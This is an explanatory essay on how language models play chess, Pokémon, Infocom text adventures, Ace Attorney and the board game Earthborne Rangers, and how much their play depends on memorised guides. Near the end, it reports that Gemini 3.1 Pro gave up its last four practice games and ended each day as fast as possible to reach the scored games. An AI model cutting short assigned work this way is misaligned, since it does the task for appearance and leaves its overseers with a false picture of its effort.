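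OpenAI's chat models did much worse. Slatton had hoped GPT-4 would reach a rating of about 1000, but even when it was given descriptions of the board and room to reason, it lost badly to a program that looked only one move ahead. *Rauno's Shortform* reports that many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves. A year later, the blogger Dynomight tested a range of models against Stockfish on low settings. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the only one that played well.

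GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher, according to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), so missing game records cannot explain its weakness. The later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant may have done some harm, but Rauno notes that Dynomight found a much smaller gap between text predictors and chat assistants in other companies' models. The form of the question also mattered. In experiments Willison describes, giving the model three worked examples greatly improved its play. It also helped to have the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing its own, which puts the task back into the form of a game record.

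### A board inside the network

Karvonen trained two networks only on game records, one character at a time. The larger had 50 million weights, which is tiny for a language model. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which Karvonen rates at about 1300. It could not have stated any rule of chess, because its vocabulary had only the 32 characters needed to write down moves. It could play without any knowledge of the kind a quiz can measure, like the skilful player in Ryle's essay who has never put a maxim into words.

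To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Karvonen used linear probes, the tool that Sobotka later used on hidden information. As the network reads a game, each of its layers produces 512 numbers. A square can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece, which makes 13 possibilities. For each possibility, the probe multiplies the 512 numbers by 512 weights of its own and adds up the results:

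score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*a*₅₁₂.

The probe's prediction for each square is the possibility with the highest score. Karvonen fitted the probes' weights on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, where they correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. Probes on an untrained network were right about 74.7%, probably because many squares are easy to guess. A weighted sum is too simple to reconstruct a chess position from a list of moves, so the network must have done most of the reconstruction.

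A network might contain this information without using it, so Karvonen tested whether editing the information changed the network's moves. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the numbers that represented it on its square, leaving the written record unchanged. If the network chooses moves from its internal board, its new moves should be legal on a board without that piece. They were legal 92% of the time, compared with about 41% without the edit, when the network usually chose to move that piece. The edit was imprecise and blurred the positions of other pawns, but it clearly changed the network's moves.

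### Strong play without search

Most chess programs search, trying out many sequences of moves before choosing one. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked how well a network could play without searching. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from 10 million Lichess games, about 15 billion estimates in all. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move once and the software picks the one with the highest rating, so it cannot make an illegal move.

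The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people in fast games, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost positions sooner, programs punish mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. In completely winning positions, the network sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game, so Stockfish chose among the network's best moves in those positions.

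The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 66.5% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the network's training data, so recall cannot explain the result. In a sample of ordinary games, 14.7% of positions were in the training data, mostly very early ones. However, the network learned from a strong program's evaluation of every possible move, while a language model is mostly trained on only the moves that people played.

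### Altered starting positions

Memorised openings don't help if the starting position changes. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) swapped the knights and bishops in the starting position and asked models whether short openings were legal. White can begin with Nf3 but not Ng3 in ordinary chess, and the reverse is true after the swap. Half of the 400 openings were legal only in ordinary chess and half only after the swap, so guessing would score 50%.

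When allowed to reason, GPT-4 scored 87.8% at judging whether chess moves were legal under ordinary rules, and 53.6% after the knights and bishops swapped places. Wu and colleagues also asked it where the knights and bishops now stood, and all 120 of its answers were right. GPT-4 could state the new position but not follow a few moves from it, which resembles the knowing-doing gap in the bandit task. The test covers only a 2023 model's judgements of legality, a much narrower task than playing a game.

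Chess960 goes further by shuffling the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements before each game, with the two bishops on different colours and the king between the rooks. The usual rules then apply. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network much like DeepMind's to predict Stockfish's best move, but let it choose any move, legal or not. They then had it play complete games of ordinary chess, Chess960 and Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns.

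| Game | Legal moves | Lichess rating | Place among six players, against weakened Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.92% | 1550 | 3rd |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 1571 | 5th |
| Horde | 95.96% | 1178 | 6th |

The network had never seen a Chess960 starting position, yet it almost always followed the rules. It did worse against Stockfish than in ordinary chess, but its Lichess rating hardly changed. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human opponents also lose the help of memorised openings, while Stockfish searches in the same way from any start. The network still ranked slightly lower among Lichess players, since its rating of 1550 in ordinary fast chess was better than 48.5% of players and its 1571 in Chess960 was better than 42.9%.

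Another method is to begin from the normal position but play random moves first. After 20 of them, the score of Karvonen's larger network against Stockfish's weakest setting fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen had also trained a probe to tell games between weak players from games between strong ones, and it classified 99.4% of the games with random starts as weak. The network had learned to predict games by players of all levels, and after 20 random moves the most likely continuation is more weak play, so the drop doesn't show that the network needs familiar positions to play well.

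Karvonen tested this by averaging the network's internal numbers over strong games, subtracting the average for weak games, and adding the difference while the network played. Its score after random starts rose to 43.2%, recovering about half of what it had lost. The adjustment made little difference in games from the normal start.

Carlini had seen a similar effect in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when the game record reached the same position through absurd moves. Carlini thought the model might be imitating weak players, or that the strange moves might have confused its internal picture of the board. Karvonen's result supports the first explanation for the small network, but the other half of that network's drop in performance remains unexplained.

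### General models in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, the competition platform Kaggle and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena, where general-purpose models play games against each other. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition, a knockout among eight models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that Game Arena's ranking comes from a larger set of games in which every model plays every other. The models received the game as text and had no tools or move validation, according to the organisers' statement in Chessdom, a chess news site. Without tools, they could not call a chess program or write one.

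Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash later took the top two places. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* points to the models' written reasoning, which includes familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. The ranking shows only how well the models play relative to one another. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026), no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words. That month, Stockfish was rated 3652 on a list for chess programs.

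Pleiss and colleagues ran the main recent test on unfamiliar positions. They used three groups of 500 positions. The first group came from well-known openings, each with at least 1,000 appearances in the database. The second came from games that began with ten random moves by each side. For the third, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, with a few checks that the position was valid. The models had to name the best move without a list of legal moves. The table shows how often they named an illegal one.

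| Model | Reasoning | Known openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | none | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT models were tested in autumn 2025 and the others in March 2026. The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and end square, and the other two are for standard notation. Claude's last figure is too high because 40% of its answers in that group hit a length limit. Of the remaining answers, 54.3% were illegal moves.

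Pleiss and colleagues measured move quality by centipawn loss, which is how much a move worsens the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, as estimated by Stockfish. They capped the loss at 1,000 and assigned that value to illegal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 9 centipawns per move in known openings, 70 after random moves and 287 with randomly placed pieces. With minimal reasoning, even its legal moves with randomly placed pieces were no better than random ones.

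Other tests let models see a list of legal moves. In Saplin's LLM Chess, models can request one while playing against a program that moves at random. Pleiss and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper on more than 50 models, report that even leading models struggled to finish games or win consistently, though reasoning models did clearly better. *ChessBench* (2026), a note that names Claude as its author, reports that such a list raised the share of Claude Opus's moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. This is weak evidence, and 8% is lower than Claude Opus 4.6 managed even with randomly placed pieces. If the figures are right, more than a quarter of its moves were illegal even with the list.

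None of these results includes GPT-6 Astra or other models from late 2026, so the error rates come from models that are no longer the strongest.

### Does a drop on unfamiliar positions mean recitation?

Pleiss and colleagues interpret their results as a failure to generalise, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have memorised. One objection is that people also do worse on strange boards. Strong players recognise familiar groups of pieces, which psychologists call chunks, and randomly placed pieces form few of these. Pleiss and colleagues accept this objection for the quality of moves, since they had no human players to compare with. The positions may also be harder. Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that never made an illegal move in the test, had average losses that ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the groups of positions.

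They consider the illegal moves stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. A person who knows the rules should get slower on a strange board but still follow them. They cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which players looked for attacks on a king. When letters replaced the usual piece symbols, both experts and novices slowed down, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

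But that task was much simpler than choosing a move, and the players could see a board. The models received a line of text in which "3k2b1", for example, describes a row with three empty squares, a black king, two empty squares, a black bishop and one empty square. Many people would probably make illegal moves if they had to play from such a line without drawing the board. Unusual rows may also be harder for models to read, because models split text into fragments based on common sequences. Pleiss and colleagues did not test other ways of describing the position.

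Most of the illegal moves also involve the rule that a player in check, meaning their king is under attack, must deal with the attack at once. The player to move was in check in 54% of the positions with randomly placed pieces, but in only 0.4% of the known openings. In one position with a check, GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture with a knight, and both moves ignored the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's moves in positions with randomly placed pieces were illegal 21.9% of the time when it was in check and 0.9% of the time otherwise. For models that reasoned little or not at all, unfamiliar positions caused more illegal moves even without a check. GPT-4o's rate was 32.7% after random moves and 51.7% with randomly placed pieces.

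The effect of reasoning is also hard to explain as recitation. Reasoning cut GPT-5's illegal moves with randomly placed pieces from 65% to 12.4%, in positions it had almost certainly never seen. It also narrowed the gap between known openings and randomly placed pieces from about 780 centipawns to about 280. Pleiss and colleagues stress that the gains were proportionally larger in familiar positions, but GPT-5 already played known openings well, so a small improvement there is a large percentage gain.

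A model that only recited games would fail soon after the opening, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the small networks did not. Models can instead learn general habits from the record, such as how pieces move and which moves tend to follow others. These habits work well in ordinary games and less reliably elsewhere. Wu and colleagues reach a similar view from their own tests, and treat reasoning and reciting as two ends of a scale. Pleiss and colleagues propose tests that could distinguish between the remaining explanations. Models could choose from a full list of legal moves, or play rare positions that can arise in real games and have the usual number of pieces and legal moves. People could also try the same random boards.

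## Pokémon and text adventures: games with published walkthroughs

A walkthrough lists each place to go, person to talk to and object to pick up, from the beginning of a game to the end. It can be more precise than a NetHack guide because the places and events are the same for every player. But unlike a chess record, it leaves out most of the actions. Following the instruction "Go north to Viridian City" may take dozens of button presses, and the player still has to find a way around the trees and fences.

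Fans have documented the Pokémon role-playing games especially thoroughly. The player explores a region of towns joined by numbered routes, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to fight. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight opponents called gym leaders, then faces the final battles. Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, from 1996, are almost the same game, set in a region called Kanto. FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, takes a person about 25 hours to finish.

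### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5

In February 2025, Anthropic used Pokémon to show what its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do, and a public stream called Claude Plays Pokémon followed. The blogger Qingze Hu, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), describes the help the model had. The harness read facts about the game from the emulator's memory and sent them to the model as text. It also gave the model a tool for moving around the map, a place to keep notes, and a second copy of Claude that criticised the notes. Even so, the model needed about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym.

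Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, list some later runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue in 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps. Gemini 3 Pro later completed a Pokémon game in 173 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 got as far as Victory Road, the cave before the final battles. Its successor, Opus 4.7, finished Red. By then the Claude harness no longer had the critic, but it let the model zoom in on parts of the screen and save pieces of screenshots for reference.

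Karten and colleagues point out that nobody can rank these results. The models played different games, one result was published in hours and another in steps, and each harness did a different share of the work. Joel Zhang, the independent developer who built Gemini's harness, once withheld all images from the model for part of the game. Gemini played roughly as well without them, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, so it must have got most of the information it needed from the harness's text. Qingze studied nine open-source harnesses for Pokémon and found that only one gave the model screenshots alone.

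In 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the cost. Fable 5's training data probably included many guides to FireRed, so the result may not show that the model could explore an unfamiliar world by sight.

### Remembering the wrong version

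Detailed memory of a game can also mislead a model. In Pokémon Blue, guards block the roads into Saffron City until the player gives them a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes, the guards want tea, which the player gets from an old woman. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model's memory of the tea misled it in Blue, where the item does not exist. The two versions share most of their map and story, so little on the screen shows which version's rule applies.

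Qingze saw a cruder mistake in an open-weight Qwen model. While playing Pokémon Crystal, the model gave its location as Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, where Red and Blue begin, although Crystal begins in a different region.

### Fable 5 in FireRed

Qingze tried to repeat Anthropic's result with a harness of about 800 lines of code. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and replied with a short sequence of button presses. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with a summary the model wrote. The game kept running while the model thought. Qingze had only a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, so the model also had to read Chinese text in a coarse pixel font.

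The run took place on 13 July 2026. Fable 5 won the first badge on turn 1,785, after $65.40 of computing at list prices. When it reached the limit of 2,000 turns, it was on Route 3 with three Pokémon.

Qingze then read the model's reasoning. On turn 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur as its first Pokémon, the model wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. After that, it planned to go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game had mentioned none of this. The shop clerk handed over the parcel 141 turns later, on turn 219.

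On Route 3, the model recognised an ordinary opponent from a line about his shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he used. It also used the English names of towns and people in its notes, although the screen showed only the Chinese names.

The instructions had told the model to trust only the screen and its notes, not its memory of Pokémon games. The model treated its memories as predictions and waited for the screen to confirm the rival's choice before moving on. Qingze thinks no instruction could remove this knowledge, because a player needs some of it even to recognise a menu or a health bar. A tester who wants to know how a model plays without a walkthrough therefore has to change the game.

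### The same model in a game without a walkthrough

For the second test, Qingze chose Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game built from FireRed's files and released in January 2026. The player joins Team Rocket, the criminal gang that the hero fights in the official games. Fable 5's training data almost certainly contains no guides to this game. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Qingze compares 2,000 turns of it with the 2,000 turns of FireRed, both played by the same model with the same harness.

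| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, partway along Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Running time | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text the model wrote, in tokens (word fragments) | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
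| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

Measured by how long a human would take to make the same progress, the model got about three times as far in FireRed as in the fan-made game. Using the middle of each range, the progress a human would make in an hour cost about $27 in FireRed and $136 in the fan-made game. Qingze also estimates that the model finished 10% of FireRed's main story and 1% of the fan-made game, but this exaggerates the difference because the fan-made game is two or three times as long.

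The model could still do a lot without a guide. It worked out the menus, caught Pokémon and saved its game. After it lost to a fellow recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its Pokémon and won. It also worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water.

Another of Qingze's examples is less convincing. The model caught a Sentret, a small furry Pokémon, and taught it Surf, a move for crossing water. Qingze says that Sentret cannot learn Surf in any official game, so the model was not relying on official lists of moves. But Sentret seems able to learn it in some official games. Even if it could not, a player can try teaching it the move and see whether the game allows it.

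The model lacked a sense of where things were. On turn 456, it stood in front of a building with a red roof and a Poké Ball sign. It noted that the building looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and walked on. On turn 1,570, a character gave it an errand at the Pokémon Center on that island. The model wrote the errand down, then went back to the base where it had started. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing which staircase might lead to the town.

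A walkthrough would have hidden this weakness. A player who knows that Viridian City is north of Pallet Town and that the parcel is in its shop hardly needs to draw a map. In the fan-made game, the model had to build one from screenshots and written notes. It started a "MAP" section in its notes, with its own abbreviations for doors and lanes, but still lost track of a building it had seen.

### How much the comparison shows

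Qingze played each game only once, and two runs of FireRed might differ a lot. The games also differ in ways other than their guides. FireRed starts in a tiny village with one road out, while Team Rocket Edition starts in a warehouse full of passages, which Qingze calls much nastier and which a person would also find harder. Qingze's own estimates of human playing time partly account for this, but nobody timed people new to either game.

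The fan-made game was also partly familiar to the model. It uses the same characters, moves and menus as the official games, and the warehouse comes from FireRed, where the hero raids it late in the story. Fable 5 recalled that the original warehouse had doors with passwords. So the model couldn't rely on knowing the story or what to do next, but it could still use most of its general knowledge of Pokémon.

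In a third run, Qingze had Fable 5 play Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese and with the same harness. Although Crystal is an old official game with many published guides, the model never got across Route 29, the first road in the game, in 763 turns and three attempts from the beginning. It knew that it had to reach Cherrygrove City and run an errand for a character called Mr. Pokémon. It also correctly worked out that players can jump down ledges but not climb them, and it kept a list of the gaps it had tried.

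Qingze attributes the difference to how detailed the model's memory was, with something like a script for Kanto but only a list of goals for Crystal. That may be right, but Qingze inferred how detailed the memory was from the same runs it is supposed to explain. Route 29 might instead be harder to read from a screenshot than FireRed's Route 1, in which case even a perfect memory of the guide might not have helped much.

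Qingze proposes two tests that would help to settle this. In the first, which Qingze names in *The Brave Wanderer* as the next experiment, the model would play FireRed with its familiar graphics but a secretly rearranged map. If the model depends on a remembered route, it should do worse than in the ordinary game, and perhaps worse than a model that remembers nothing, because it would follow a route that no longer works. The rearranged map would have to be about as difficult as the original, or the test would have the same problem as the fan-made game.

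The second is a quiz on obscure facts about FireRed, such as which Pokémon the boy in shorts uses first. Qingze wants to give it to Fable 5, GPT, Gemini and some smaller models, mainly to find out whether Anthropic trained its model specially on Pokémon. The quiz would also measure what each model knows separately from how it plays, which the comparison still lacks. A similar quiz about Crystal would test Qingze's explanation for the failure on Route 29.

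### The PokéAgent Challenge

In 2025, Karten and colleagues organised a competition with common rules to replace these scattered runs, and more than 100 teams took part. The organisers argue that Pokémon is a good test partly because so much has been written about it. A model's training data will include the type chart, the damage formulas and players' rankings of the best Pokémon, but recalling these facts is a different task from making a long series of good decisions with incomplete information.

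Pokémon battles between two players show the difference between knowing about a game and playing it well. Any guide explains that water attacks do extra damage to fire Pokémon, so a player facing a fire Pokémon might choose a water attack. But both players choose at the same time, and the opponent may expect this and swap in a Pokémon that resists water. The player has to guess what the opponent will do, often without knowing which other Pokémon are on the opposing team. Each turn offers about nine options, a battle lasts 20 to 100 turns, and the outcome of each attack depends partly on luck.

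The competition's battling track used a simulator called Pokémon Showdown. The final tournaments had 16 places, eight for each of two sets of rules. Teams that built on the organisers' programs, which were trained by reinforcement learning, took 13 of them. Another reinforcement-learning program took one place, and a search program took two by qualifying under both sets of rules. None of the top entries relied on a language model's reasoning. The organisers' strongest programs could compete with top human players but were not better than all of them.

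Language models also made a kind of mistake in battles that a lack of knowledge doesn't explain. After a small tactical error, weaker models tended to make further errors in battles they could still have won, which Karten and colleagues describe as panic.

Karten and colleagues also compared 16 models' battle results with their scores on 49 ordinary tests. Models that do well on those tests tend to battle better, with large exceptions. The average strength of the relation was 0.45 and the highest was 0.77, where 0 means no relation between two rankings and 1 means the same order. Karten and colleagues call battling "nearly orthogonal" to such tests, meaning almost unrelated, which seems too strong.

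In the speedrunning track, programs had to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as quickly as possible. The route has 15 milestones, and 6 of the 22 valid entries reached all of them.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 min |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 min |
| Average human player | 1 h 22 min |
| anthonys, the fastest team using a language model throughout | 1 h 29 min |
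| Gemini 3 Flash with the organisers' harness | about 2 h 24 min on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the organisers' harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

Heatz used a language model only at the start, to divide the route into smaller goals and write a simple program for each one. The team then trained neural networks to imitate those programs and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The language model's written knowledge supplied the plan and a rough first attempt, and practice made the play fast. Cupiał and colleagues found something similar in NetHack, where their small model did best when it imitated a larger one before practising.

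Pokémon Emerald kept running while the language models were generating responses, so their times make their decisions look worse than they were. A team called Deepest, which used a language model and harness, came fifth by time but needed only 649 steps, compared with 1,608 for Heatz.

Without a harness, the leading models made practically no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in conversations. General coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI did not help enough, because the models lost track of what they had already done. Karten and colleagues conclude that a harness with memory, planning and other aids is essential for any progress. A few months later, Fable 5 earned its first badge in FireRed with only its notes, its summaries and the buttons, which suggests that stronger models need far less help, although Fable 5 also remembered the game very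 well.

Karten and colleagues show that models played poorly in games that people have written about extensively. They did not ask the models what they knew about Emerald or about battles, so their results do not directly measure a knowing-doing gap. We don't know whether a model that wandered around the first town could have recited the way out.

### Text adventures with the hints supplied

Another way to test the value of written guidance is to give it to a model and see how much its play improves. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) did this with 25 text adventures from Infocom, the leading maker of such games in the 1980s. The game describes a place, the player types a command such as "take wrench", and the game describes what happens. Some of these games take a person more than 30 hours.

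Infocom also sold hint booklets called InvisiClues, which answered questions about each puzzle in steps, from a nudge to something close to the solution. One question in Zork I is how to operate the control panel at a dam. From the hints, a player learns that the wrench can turn the bolt once the panel is active, and that there are buttons in the Maintenance Room. The player still has to find the wrench and the room, press the right button, carry the wrench to the dam and turn the bolt.

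Each model played every game twice, once with the complete booklet in its prompt and once without. Both times, it had the name of the game, the text of any printed material Infocom had put in the box, and the full history of its play. It had 500 steps and could return to any earlier point in the game. Phan and colleagues marked the events a player has to reach to finish each game. A model's progress is the largest share of these events it reached in each game, averaged over the 25 games.

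| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 |

No model finished any game without hints. These results are from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the two columns.

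Solutions to these games have been on the internet for decades, yet the hints nearly doubled GPT-5's progress and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by even more. The hints would have helped little if the models had remembered the solutions in full, so the models probably did not know them in enough detail or could not recall them at the right moment. A model that plays badly despite the published guides may therefore know less about the game than people assume.

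The hints also helped some models far more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini had nearly the same scores without them, but the same hint booklets raised Gemini's score by 37 percentage points, GPT-4.1's by 15 and Grok 3 mini's by 10. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained only 1 point. Some models were evidently much better at turning written hints into commands. The length of the booklets may explain part of the difference, since a model that handles long prompts badly might have trouble finding the right hint.

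GPT-5 left 20 of the 25 games unfinished even with the answers at hand. Extending play to 800 steps raised its progress only a little, to 74.7%. Phan and colleagues found that models lost track of their own actions, which hint booklets don't cover, as the history grew, sometimes past 100,000 tokens. In Zork I, models misremembered which room they had dropped a matchbook in. In Wishbringer, most models could climb a cliff but had trouble getting down, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own record.

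*claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes the opposite test, a text adventure with no published solution. The ten-room game was written in April 2026 and tried on new models as they came out. Its hardest puzzle has a crank that turns a room two rooms away. The player hears grinding through the walls and sees a diagram change, and has to explore to find out what has moved. Earlier models often misidentified the crank's purpose as changing the diagram.

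Claude Opus 5 finished the game about four months later, in 76 turns, where a perfect player would need 48. It first guessed that the crank moved the entrance hall, then that it opened a lock. It checked both guesses and found them wrong, but on the way back from the second check it noticed a new opening. Its harness helped a lot by providing a map tool and a record of causes and effects, and by making the model review its guesses before each move. This was one success in a small game, and the author had adjusted the harness the night before. Still, the model could not have remembered the solution, and the author checked that the harness had not leaked it.

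The same author mentions that models had played Zork badly up to April 2026, despite the many walkthroughs online, and suggests two reasons. Walkthroughs may be rare in the training data, or models may find it hard to turn a description of what a player does into actions of their own. When given hints, strong models used the written guidance quite well, which fits the first reason better. The second reason may matter more for weak models.

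### Checking for recited scripts

Some games consist mostly of dialogue, so a model that remembers the script could know the answers in advance. In Ace Attorney, the player is a defence lawyer who questions witnesses and presents evidence that contradicts them. Fans have published transcripts of the trials. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six games, including Ace Attorney, and the paper's 2025 version describes the method used to look for memorised material.

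Hu and colleagues had the models reproduce the script and used a program to measure how similar their versions were to the fans' transcripts. Models whose text was closer to the transcripts also tended to score higher in the game, especially within a group of six models. They then masked the names, reworded the text and required the models to reason about the evidence. Similarity to the transcripts no longer predicted the scores after these changes, and the new ranking followed the quality of the models' reasoning, as rated by a judge.

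This suggests that recall had been helping some models. But a stronger model may both remember more text and reason better, which would produce the same relation without any recitation during play. With so few models, one or two unusual results could also create or remove the relation. And because the changes both disguised the text and demanded more reasoning, it's hard to tell which effect changed the ranking.

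Hu and colleagues found no such pattern in Super Mario Bros., where the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right. They shuffled pictures from the first level and had the models put them in order. Only a few models did moderately well, and the models that ordered the pictures better did not consistently play the game better. Knowing what comes next is less useful in Mario because the player still has to time each jump.

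## Earthborne Rangers: rules in hand and repeated practice

A model may play badly because it doesn't know enough about the game, as was probably the case in the text adventures where hint booklets helped so much. EBR-bench, a test described in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), largely rules out this explanation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, gave models the rules and the text of the cards, then had them play the same game repeatedly. The models still had to work out a good strategy for themselves.

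Earthborne Rangers is a board game in which the player explores a wilderness, takes on missions and deals with dangerous creatures and obstacles. Epoch AI chose it partly because it is fairly obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. It also consists almost entirely of cards, so a model that interprets images poorly can still play it well. A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days. The test covers the first five, which take a person two to four hours. In that time, a player can complete up to 21 objectives, a mix of missions, rewards and notable events.

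Each model played these five days 10 or 30 times. It had the rulebook, a card database and the map, plus a text tool for finding routes if it had trouble with pictures. Epoch AI encouraged the models to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. A model with 30 playthroughs could therefore experiment freely in the first 24.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and stayed far below the expert score of 20, which one experienced player recalled from a single playthrough. Epoch AI still expects that the models did better than many beginners would. It guesses that a new player would complete between 0 and 8 objectives in a first game, usually towards the lower end. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 from the previous year, but only because their first games were better. That trend is uncertain,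 since each model had at most three runs and the older GPT-5.2 may have been about as good as GPT-5.5.

### Fatigue and the length of a day

An attack in Earthborne Rangers causes fatigue, whereas in most games it reduces the player's health. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the top of the player's deck. The player also draws cards to play from this deck, and the day ends when it is empty, so more fatigue leaves the player with fewer cards and less time to use them.

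| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula. If the deck starts the day with 24 cards and the player draws one each round, then

rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round).

This gives the expert 24 ÷ 1.6 = 15 rounds a day and the two models 24 ÷ 3.1 = 7.7. If every day lasts until the deck is empty, the expert has about 75 rounds over the five days, the models have 39 and a random player has 27. So the models had to complete the same objectives in about half as many rounds as the expert.

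The formula also shows that preventing fatigue helps a player more if they already take little of it. Taking one less point of fatigue per round would give a random player 1.5 extra rounds a day and the models 3.7.

Creatures and obstacles keep causing fatigue until the player deals with them. An expert does this each round with few resources, leaving enough for the objectives. The models often went straight for an objective and took fatigue they could have avoided. Epoch AI considers this the main limit on their scores.

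However, low fatigue does not always mean good play. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up its last four practice games, playthroughs 21 to 24, to reach the games that counted. It took very little fatigue in them because it ended each day as fast as it could, by means that caused none.

### Few decks tried

Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. Epoch AI sorts the decks into 32 types, based on four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles. The best deck may allow a score twice as high as the worst, so the choice of deck is the most important one in the game.

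The models tried few of these types. Each model used its most common type in 50% to 100% of its practice games. Newer models did not try a wider range, and the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

This resembles the bandit task, in which Gemma2 left many buttons untried. But a deck is much harder to test than a button, because the player has to finish a whole playthrough, and a bad result may come from bad luck or poor tactics instead of a weak deck. Ten playthroughs are too few to compare all 32 types properly, but a model that uses the same type in every practice game learns nothing about the others.

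### General advice and step-by-step advice

To find out whether the models' own notes were the problem, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. With the guide, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives than in the ordinary test with ten playthroughs. Epoch AI calls this gain modest because the guide was close to an answer key.

Epoch AI later replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and lists steps to follow during the game. The new guide produced a larger gain, but Epoch AI's note does not give the size of that gain.

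The larger gain fits Ryle's point that a player may know a maxim and not see how to apply it. Someone who reads "deal with threats before pursuing objectives" still has to find an efficient way to stop each threat, while in a list of steps many of these decisions are already made.

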